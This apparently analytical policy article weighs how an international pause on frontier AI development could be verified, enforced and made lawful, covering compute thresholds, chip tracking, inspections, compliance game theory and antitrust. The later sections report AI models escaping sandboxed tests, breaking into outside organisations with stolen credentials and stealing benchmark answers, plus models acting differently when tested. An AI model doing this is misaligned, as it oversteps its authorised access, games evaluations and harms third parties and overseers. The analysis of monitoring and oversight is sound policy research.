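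Few sites could hold 320,000 H100s. Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 300,000, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But the largest developers have far more in total. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million by the end of 2025, so the forbidden run would occupy about a fifth of its chips for three months, or a twentieth for a year. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The run would cost 2% to 4% of that.

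The calculation also goes out of date quickly. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year as researchers find better methods. At that rate, a model that takes 320,000 chips today would take about 185,000 after six months and only 4,000 after four years. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research mainly for this reason, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". For a pause of a few months, a limit on large runs would probably achieve most of the aim. A pause of several years would also need limits on research, as would a shorter one if AI systems were already making the methods improve much faster.

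### What can outsiders see?

Satellites could easily detect a 450-megawatt site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that they can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, the power demand of around 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size uses cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower.

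One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit depends on that single analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but data centres below that size are much harder to find. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

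Electricity records would narrow the search. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, whereas a data centre uses about the same amount around the clock. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, up to 500 megawatts at the largest, but investigators could visit every site with a steady load of that size. They couldn't visit every site that uses as much power as 100 H100s, because millions of ordinary businesses have similar demand. They would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government running a secret project would be unlikely to arrange.

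Chip sales give a different kind of evidence. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is three times as many as the run in the example needs, so sales records alone couldn't rule out a hidden run. But the missing chips would still need a building to house them, and satellites would have a good chance of spotting it.

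All these methods are best at finding data centres that nobody is trying to hide, and they reveal little about what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore separates finding the chips from showing that they aren't being used for a large training run. Another task is to prove that the results of a safety test are authentic.

### Registers and inspectors

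*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a design that much of the later work builds on. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that each saved copy matched a run the developer had declared. Governments would track new chips so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

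Inspectors could check a random sample of a company's chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices on the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so the system could still work if one failed. All of them work better if inspectors know where the chips are.

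A register would show how many chips each country has and where they are. Under the MIRI draft, countries would have 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100s, with serial numbers where available. They would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. No such international register exists, though manufacturers' sales records would be a start. The register would also reveal which military sites hold chips.

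Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips, which Goldstein considered essential to a pause, would work today because so few factories make them. The main weakness is the chips already sold. When Shavit wrote in 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands. The stock is now many times larger, and every year without a register adds more chips that somebody will have to find later.

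Inspectors at a declared site could compare the chips with the register, seal equipment and confirm that machines were off. Nobody does this for AI, but it's routine in the nuclear industry. The US regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place around the world.

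The draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, to keep foreign inspectors from learning military or commercial secrets. The main weakness of inspection is that people may be unable to tell what a chip is computing even when standing next to it. Inspectors also need access to undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of any site in a member country at short notice, but Scher notes that no country has ever used this right.

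### Sensors and declared work

Sensors could show what the chips are doing. A chip that kept a secure log of its own activity would provide the most complete information. Many chips already have some of the necessary security features, because customers want to protect their data. Inspectors could also put devices on the cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange much more data than serving a finished model does, so measuring the traffic helps to tell the two apart. An agreement could also require slow cables, which would make large-scale training impractical but still let people use existing models. Power meters are the simplest sensors, but they are better at measuring how hard the chips are working than at identifying the type of work.

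These devices could expose a lab's most valuable secrets, since the data passing between chips can reveal the model itself. Baker and colleagues propose analysing this data confidentially, inside hardware that both sides have checked. The main weakness is trust in the equipment, because each side would worry that the other had tampered with a sensor or that a chip maker had built in a hidden flaw. The paper, which drew on 18 expert interviews, found a plausible solution to every problem it identified, but many of these solutions have yet to be built or tested against serious attempts to cheat.

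Sensors would be most useful alongside a declaration of what the chips had done. Suppose a data centre with 320,000 chips declares that it used 80% of its capacity to serve customers over 90 days. If the power meters suggest that the chips were busy the whole time, inspectors should ask about the other 20%, which would be enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

They could also rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work and check whether the results matched. This would require a separate computer that both sides trusted. Because that computer would need access to the lab's code and data, the lab would want it to report only whether the declaration was accurate. Researchers have worked on such checks for years, but nobody has a version that would work reliably if a government tried to defeat it. One unsolved problem is how to recognise code and data that someone has designed to pass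 a partial check.

A rule against automated research would need further checks. Scher lists 28 possible measures for enforcing limits on research, and thinks automated measures would work best at known labs. For instance, an AI system could read a lab's code, or the questions and answers passing through its models, and alert a human inspector only when it found something suspicious. Labs already screen for dangerous requests this way. They would find it much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the screening covers everything, and the AI reviewer might miss things, or even help hide them.

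Scher also suggests that inspectors check each approved training run for unfamiliar methods, which would be a sign that someone had been doing forbidden research. This would make secret research less useful. A small hidden team might discover a better training method, but it would still want a big cluster to take full advantage of it, and inspectors would be monitoring nearly all of those.

Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared work couldn't explain. Such an improvement would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove a violation, because nobody can predict a model's capabilities very well, and some models behave differently during tests.

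### Staff and whistleblowers

Whistleblowers could reveal unregistered data centres. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use, since they need no complex new technology. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so it would be feasible to tell most of them the rules and how to report a breach.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a good model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows.

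Employees know many secrets that have nothing to do with an agreement, so a reporting programme would need private channels and a narrow list of things to report. It is hard to say how well it would work, because that depends on how many people are involved in a secret project and how loyal they are. A government could choose people it trusted and threaten the rest. Lie detectors wouldn't help much, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

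Automating AI research would make all this harder. A project that relies on thousands of researchers is likely to include someone who objects, but one in which AI agents do the research would need chips and perhaps only a few people to run the data centre. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, especially if AI systems become good at research before an agreement starts. This strengthens the June report's argument for starting early, because automated research would most weaken whistleblowing, which is the most readily available check.

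### How long would it take, and what would it cost?

Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly quickly. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, though moving smaller clusters into monitored buildings would take longer and might require new construction.

Secure features inside chips are much further off. The draft's estimate comes from a 2024 study for the think tank CNAS, which estimated that mechanisms able to resist a capable government afraid of getting caught would take two to five years. Scher and colleagues saw little progress in the following year, so they kept the same range. Adding the features to existing chips might take another one to two years, and replacing those chips with new ones might take four. Counting from November 2025, the retrofitted version would be ready between late 2028 and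 late 2032. Only the fastest schedule would have it ready by the end of 2028, the date by which Clark forecasts a self-building AI system. Weaker versions might be ready within months, but rival governments would have less reason to trust them.

Until the sensors work, the crude alternative is to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, as the MIRI draft would require owners to do. Governments could start requiring this now, and a power meter would help confirm that the chips were off. But at Denain and Wu's rental prices, leaving 320,000 chips idle for 90 days would waste between $1 billion and $2.1 billion, as much as the forbidden run would have cost. It would also take existing services away from their users, so an agreement that relied on it would probably be unpopular.

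Better sensors would therefore reduce the cost of a pause and could help it last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. If the supply of chips keeps growing during the pause, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier faster, and the other country has less time to respond. In one example, the agreement can hold for about 19 months, and cheaper monitoring helps extend this to nearly 32. These numbers rest on illustrative assumptions and aren't a forecast, but the model suggests that inspectors would need to track new chips even during a pause that limited only training runs.

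### Are training runs easier to hide than missile silos?

Anthropic wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Whether this is true depends mostly on the size of the run. The table repeats the earlier calculation for smaller runs, each lasting 90 days.

| Operations | H100s needed | Power | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | Very probably, even if someone tried to hide it |
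| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | Usually, but a determined government might hide it |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Perhaps, with several kinds of evidence |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 450 kW | Probably only with inside information |
| 10²² | 3 | 4.5 kW | No |

At the top of the table, Anthropic's claim is wrong about the data centre, because satellites would have many chances to photograph it during its long construction. But the claim is right about the training run, because a known data centre could switch from serving customers to training a model without any change visible to satellites.

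In the lower rows of the table, the claim is also right about the building. Barnett's figures imply that training a frontier model in 2025 took roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, so a government might be able to repeat such a run at a site that satellites could miss. It would need more chips than the table suggests if it also had to do the experiments that led up to the run, which use most of a lab's research compute, and fewer if it only wanted to improve a strong model it already had. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for such further training, and about 32 chips could reach that limit in 90 days.

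Anthropic warned that a secret developer could take the lead. Copying last year's models wouldn't be enough for that. The developer would need either a larger training run, which is harder to hide, or much better methods, which it could look for on a few chips. Limits on large training runs would work fairly well against the first approach. Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect the search for better methods, and the June report's evidence suggests that AI is making that search faster.

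Koopmanschap and Barten, like Scher, expect hidden data centres to be the hardest problem in the long run. They assume that inspectors could always shut down a known site if other checks failed. The pause Anthropic described would involve a handful of well-known labs. Their largest data centres are already public knowledge, and they would want to keep serving customers. For these labs, the more urgent problem is showing that a busy data centre isn't training the next model.

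## Why would rivals keep such an agreement, and what would it have to say?

Inspectors would have to catch enough breaches of a pause, early enough, to make cheating not worth the risk, though they would not have to catch every one. The number they would need to catch depends on how much a lab could gain by continuing in secret. Anthropic called the incentive to do so "enormous", because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

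### When is cheating a bad bet?

Suppose a lab has joined a pause and is deciding whether to keep training in secret. Its decision depends on four quantities:

- B, the value to the lab of a pause that everyone keeps
- G, what it gains if it cheats and nobody notices
- C, what it loses if the others catch it
- p, the chance that they catch it in time, before the secret work gives it a lead

Keeping the pause is worth B. Cheating pays G with probability 1 − p and costs C with probability p. The lab therefore complies when

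B ≥ (1 − p)G − pC

which rearranges to

p ≥ (G − B) / (G + C)

With G = 10, B = 4 and C = 5, the lab complies if p is at least 6/15, or 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the four quantities. But they show that a pause could hold even if inspectors missed more than half of all violations.

If the incentive really is enormous, G might be 100 instead of 10. Inspectors would then need a 91% chance of catching a cheat in time, far higher than they could guarantee with today's methods. Raising the penalty to 100 would bring the figure back down to 48%, so penalties have to grow with the incentive to cheat.

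The labs would also value a pause differently, because a pause freezes the ranking, which suits the leader better than a lab in fifth place. An agreement has to be strict enough that even the party that likes it least will comply. If the trailing lab puts B at 1, with G and C at their original values, it complies only when p is at least 0.6.

When nobody can detect cheating, each lab does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer a pause to a race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

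### What if the labs fear the technology?

So far, winning the race has counted only as a gain, but a lab may also fear losing control of its own models. If it thinks a secret training run has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster that it values at −20, G is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. That is the same as B, so the lab has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. If it puts the chance of disaster at 10%, G is 7 and the required p is 0.25.

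Once G falls below B, the labs' situation changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, in which each lab wants to stop as long as it is confident that the others will. Inspectors would still be useful, but mainly to reassure each lab that the others had stopped.

There is some evidence that this kind of fear affects what labs do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be a secure test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. He later said developers might have to pace AI progress so that society had time to prepare for new capabilities.

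However, this only works if a lab fears its own models. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. A lab that mainly fears its rivals' models has an extra reason to cheat, because falling behind would mean leaving the future to people it trusts less. Anthropic argues against stopping alone on similar grounds.

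### Five parties

In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said the United States had "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If five parties join a pause and each is independently 90% likely to comply, the chance that all of them do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Raising that to 90% would require each party to be about 98% likely to comply.

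This calculation assumes that the labs decide independently, which they probably wouldn't, because they would face the same inspectors and read the same news about the dangers. If they always complied or cheated together, the chance that all five complied would be 90%, so the true figure is likely between the calculated one and 90%.

Doubt about the others also weakens each lab's reasons to comply. Suppose a lab that keeps the pause while another cheats loses 5. With four other labs, each 90% reliable, there is a 66% chance that all four comply. Keeping the pause is then worth 0.66 × 4 − 0.34 × 5, or about 0.9 instead of 4, and the required p rises from 0.4 to about 0.6. If inspectors can't achieve that, the lab becomes less reliable too, which gives the other four more reason to doubt it. An agreement could collapse this way even if no lab wanted to break it.

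### Coordinated pausing

The open letter of March 2023 asked every lab to stop at once. Six months later, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that labs stop only when a test gives them a reason to. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping someone develop a biological weapon.
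2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to any that are already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers hear of the failure, either directly, through a public announcement or from a third party. They then pause work on their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. An outside body should probably oversee this.
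5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold.

The third step matters most for incentives. Normally, a lab that finds a dangerous ability and stops falls behind, so it has a reason not to look very hard. Under this scheme its rivals stop too, so it loses much less by being honest.

But a lab could also trigger a pause dishonestly, either to protect its lead or to catch up with competitors. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent testing and whistleblower programmes to make such dishonesty riskier. They also warn that labs might keep refining their methods on small models during a pause, then make a sudden leap when it ends.

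In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is harder to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough, and Alaga and Schuett left that open. They also left open how similar two models must be for one to be paused because of the other.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, labs promise nothing and respond to public pressure. In another, they sign a contract with penalties and an independent arbitrator. In a third, they all hire the same auditor, who tests every lab's models and tells the other labs when a model fails. In the strictest, the law requires the tests and the pause. They thought the shared auditor was the most promising option in the near term, but wanted a legal requirement eventually.

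### What starts a pause, what ends it, and who decides?

Favaro and Clark left these three questions blank. Proposals now exist for each, though none is complete.

A failed capability test is the most obvious trigger, but it is a poor one if the lab grades its own test. Anthropic learned this from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more capable models. Under the old version, reaching a higher capability threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic later argued this had given it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold. Labs could also train models to pass the tests. Keeping the questions secret and having someone outside the lab run the tests would help.

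An incident is harder to explain away. In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had escaped from test environments and broken into the systems of three organisations. It then paused outside cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own internal tests, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026). Nobody had to argue about whether a threshold had been crossed. But an incident trigger works only after something has gone wrong, and the first serious loss of control might be irreversible.

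A standing speed limit would avoid the need for anyone to declare an emergency. In November, Amodei listed five principles for legislation, including a limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement (each principle is discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Such a limit applies whether or not a particular model looks dangerous, so it is better suited than a capability test to a future in which, as Favaro and Clark feared, nobody can tell whether alignment is getting better or worse.

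Alaga and Schuett suggest that a pause might end only once a model passes harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. This is sensible, because a lab could otherwise adjust the model until it barely passed. But a pause might then never end, since they acknowledge that existing safety techniques may not be enough to fix some models, and few labs would agree to an indefinite pause. A fixed end date, on the other hand, could arrive before anyone understood what had gone wrong. A reasonable compromise would be a pause that expires after a few months unless the adjudicator finds that the models are still failing and renews it. Even Anthropic's own small pause in the summer had no such terms, as its announcement didn't specify when outside testing would resume.

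The agreement would also need an adjudicator. Dave Karpf, writing about Amodei's September essay on pacing, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and the title of his article names one person he thinks shouldn't be in charge (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). The labs could vote, but each would have billions of dollars at stake. An independent auditor would have less at stake, though labs may hesitate to give one organisation that much power.

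Several people have proposed a public body instead. Amodei has suggested an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wants a body to review models before launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Both ideas, like much of the Asilomar guidance, cover the release of models, so they would largely miss self-improvement inside a lab. A national agency would also have no authority over labs abroad, and foreign governments would be unlikely to accept its word that American labs had stopped. The most likely arrangement is probably a regulator in each country applying the same tests, with some way for each to check the others' results.

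### Could a pause be illegal?

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic called for a "lawful", verifiable and effective mechanism for coordinated pacing. The word "lawful" was new, and the June report does not mention antitrust law. Anthropic most likely added the word because an agreement among competitors to stop developing better products may break antitrust law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the reasons behind them. A pause is, in form, an agreement to limit output, so Felstead thinks a court might strike it down without considering whether it made anyone safer.

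Safety might not be a good defence under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some room to argue that frontier AI is different, because the risks are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a lab. The distinction isn't clean, because a bridge collapse can also kill people who never hired an engineer.

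The legal risk depends on which version of coordinated pausing the labs choose. The table lists Alaga and Schuett's four versions with Felstead's assessment of the risk under American law.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who lets work resume | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each lab for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
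| Contract between labs | The other labs, through penalties | The labs together | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Lower than for a contract, but still real |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Largely gone, because the labs are obeying the law |

A promise to stop, a duty to report, inspections and penalties would make a pause hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed. Lawyers who wanted to protect a lab from an antitrust suit would therefore advise it to accept a lower p and a lower C in the compliance model. Alaga and Schuett suggest that, to stay within the law, labs should avoid retaliating against developers that don't take part, which would remove one way to pressure a holdout.

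European law raises the same problem, and an American exemption would not protect the labs in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, while Article 101(3) allows an exemption. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examined how both provisions would apply to cooperation between AI developers.

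On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all publicly agreed with him that day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies had made an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions worth less (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

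Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, especially since the essay called for the government to help make the discussions possible. But even a weak case can be expensive to defend, and Felstead expects a lab's lawyers to worry about years of litigation and triple damages even if they think they would win.

### What would make it lawful?

The smallest remedy is government advice. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the department answers in a business review letter. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives similar advisory opinions. The two agencies were already consulting on new guidelines for collaboration between competitors. In its response to the consultation, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for "clear antitrust safe harbors" for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

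Clearer antitrust guidance would help with some things a pause needs. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this limit as a possible example of antitrust uncertainty holding back safety work. Any check on self-improvement would have to cover unreleased models. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. He may well be right about testing and shared standards, but agreeing to stop development is a much bigger step.

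In his essay, Amodei asked for slightly more than guidance: a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". This would let the labs discuss a pause but wouldn't by itself permit them to carry one out. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. Both positions could be correct, because the labs can do a lot separately before they need to promise each other anything.

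A waiver or letter from a federal agency also can't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. Only Congress could block such suits, either by exempting a pause from antitrust law or by requiring one.

An antitrust exemption has little political support. Senators sought to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give one to such powerful companies. In November, the Chamber of Commerce, an American business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists about the idea. Most rejected an exemption but thought guidance would be useful (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)). One said industries had long used safety as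 an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another warned that new technology might soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete.

Felstead argues that a legal requirement to pause would be the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with anyone. It would also improve compliance, because a regulator can demand documents and interview staff, which raises p, and impose fines, which raises C. If the only sanction is a contractual penalty, a lab could decide that the lead is worth the money and pay it. However, Felstead considers legislation the least likely remedy in the near term, and a US law would cover only part of the international pause that Anthropic described.

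### What if nobody can punish a cheat?

The Internet Governance Project objects that even if inspectors could reliably detect a violation, complying governments could not enforce the pause on a large and powerful country that refused to stop. The group bases part of its argument on its experience trying to help create a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It found that people knew what needed to be done but could not get rival states to commit to it.

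The best reply is that the other countries don't need to punish a cheat, because they can resume what they had paused, as the United States was free to do after leaving the INF Treaty. If the cheat values the pause, it loses something when the pause ends. With no further penalty, C is 0, and the required p in the original example rises from 0.4 to 0.6. That is harder for inspectors to reach, though they might still manage it.

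This reply fails if a cheat keeps most of its lead after the others find out. Suppose it still comes out 5 ahead, so that C is −5. That is more than the 4 it would get from a pause, so the lab or country will cheat even if it is certain to be caught. Without enforcement, detection therefore has to come early to deter cheating. The others would have time to catch up if they found a secret data centre under construction, but might not if they found a finished model that can improve itself. Governments could also cut off a cheat's supply of new chips, though this would work slowly against a country that already had plenty.

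The reply is also weaker on commitment. The Internet Governance Project thinks states are unlikely to join an institution that requires them to share data and perhaps give up competitive advantages. Better technology could reduce the amount of data they would have to share, but a government that expects to win the race and doesn't fear the result would still have little reason to want a pause.

### Would a pause be a cartel?

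A cartel profits by agreeing to produce less than its members would if they competed. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

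The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. During a pause, the leading labs could keep selling their existing models and save much of what they spend on developing new ones. Customers would wait longer for better models, and no rival could win them over by releasing one. The labs would profit from the pause whether or not they had agreed to it for safety.

A pause that binds only the leading companies does little to protect them from competition, because everyone behind them can keep going and catch up. It protects the leaders only if it also holds back smaller companies. Anthropic's worry about the least cautious developers is also a reason for broad limits, since keeping those developers from catching up means applying the limits to them too. A pause that fully answered Anthropic's safety concern would therefore be the kind most useful to a cartel.

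The effect on newcomers depends heavily on where the limit is set. A limit as strict as the one in the MIRI draft would stop them from even matching models that are already public. A limit of 10²⁷ operations would let them come close to the frontier and compete with the leaders on price and quality, but it would also let careless developers get closer. An agreement could also avoid restricting prices, customers and existing products, and let someone the leading labs don't pay decide whether to extend a pause. The labs could still save money during a pause, but these terms would make it much harder for them to use one to keep competitors out.

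## What did rival companies and the US government do?

By December 2026, the heads of Anthropic's main rivals had publicly agreed that AI development should slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some training for a few weeks. The US government had forced two of Anthropic's models out of use for part of the summer, and six companies had signed a list of safety promises at the White House. But no lab could check whether another had stopped, and Anthropic had made its willingness to pause depend on such checks.

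### OpenAI's two statements in June

OpenAI's call for democratic governments to set the rules was not a reply to Anthropic's report, since it came a day earlier, on 3 June. OpenAI's governance framework from that month would have strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), explains that CAISI would become the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. This would help the government track AI progress, whereas Anthropic wanted a way to slow it.

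The commentary also criticises OpenAI for presenting its requirements as a list when some of them depend on others. For instance, companies can't publish comparable safety results until someone has settled which tests to run.

On 8 June OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". This is much the same option that Favaro and Clark wanted, with an institution to run it. However, OpenAI didn't say what it would do if other labs slowed down, and it gave no date for the organisation beyond "ultimately".

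The same essay lists an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. Altman and Pachocki thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They saw no conflict between this goal and slowing down when needed, because they believed alignment research would need such systems to make fast progress. If they are right, slowing all automated research would also delay the safety work that a slowdown should make time for.

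### The Hugging Face breach and the July letter

The subject became more urgent in July, when two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, and stole the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, were in a sealed environment but got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police, all before OpenAI had connected it with its own test.

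Redwood Research, a non-profit safety group that OpenAI brought in afterwards, concluded that the models had been trying to get a high score, not pursuing a longer-term scheme. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did, which raises doubts about OpenAI's monitoring.

On 28 July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei, Clark, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

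The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools for "automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

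The letter's request is close to what Anthropic had asked for in June. The main difference is that the signatories addressed the US government, whereas Favaro and Clark had not asked anyone in particular to act. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies within hours, which was easy because it required nothing of them.

### Two labs stop training

In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations, and Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic described "motivated reasoning" in the model, which kept concluding that it was in a simulation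 after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

Both companies used the time to add controls. OpenAI installed monitoring that alerts its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and calls a human. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

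In June, Favaro and Clark had argued that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. The summer's pauses suggest that a lab will still pause alone if its own models frighten it enough. Those pauses were short and covered only some training, so neither lab risked much of its competitive position. Nobody outside the labs could have confirmed the pauses at the time.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Neither pause was predictable. OpenAI had promised to pause development if a model reached the "critical" tier of its safety policy, and several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have met that standard. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had, so the first serious incident showed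 the weakness of letting a lab judge whether its own model has reached the threshold for a pause.

### Amodei's three steps

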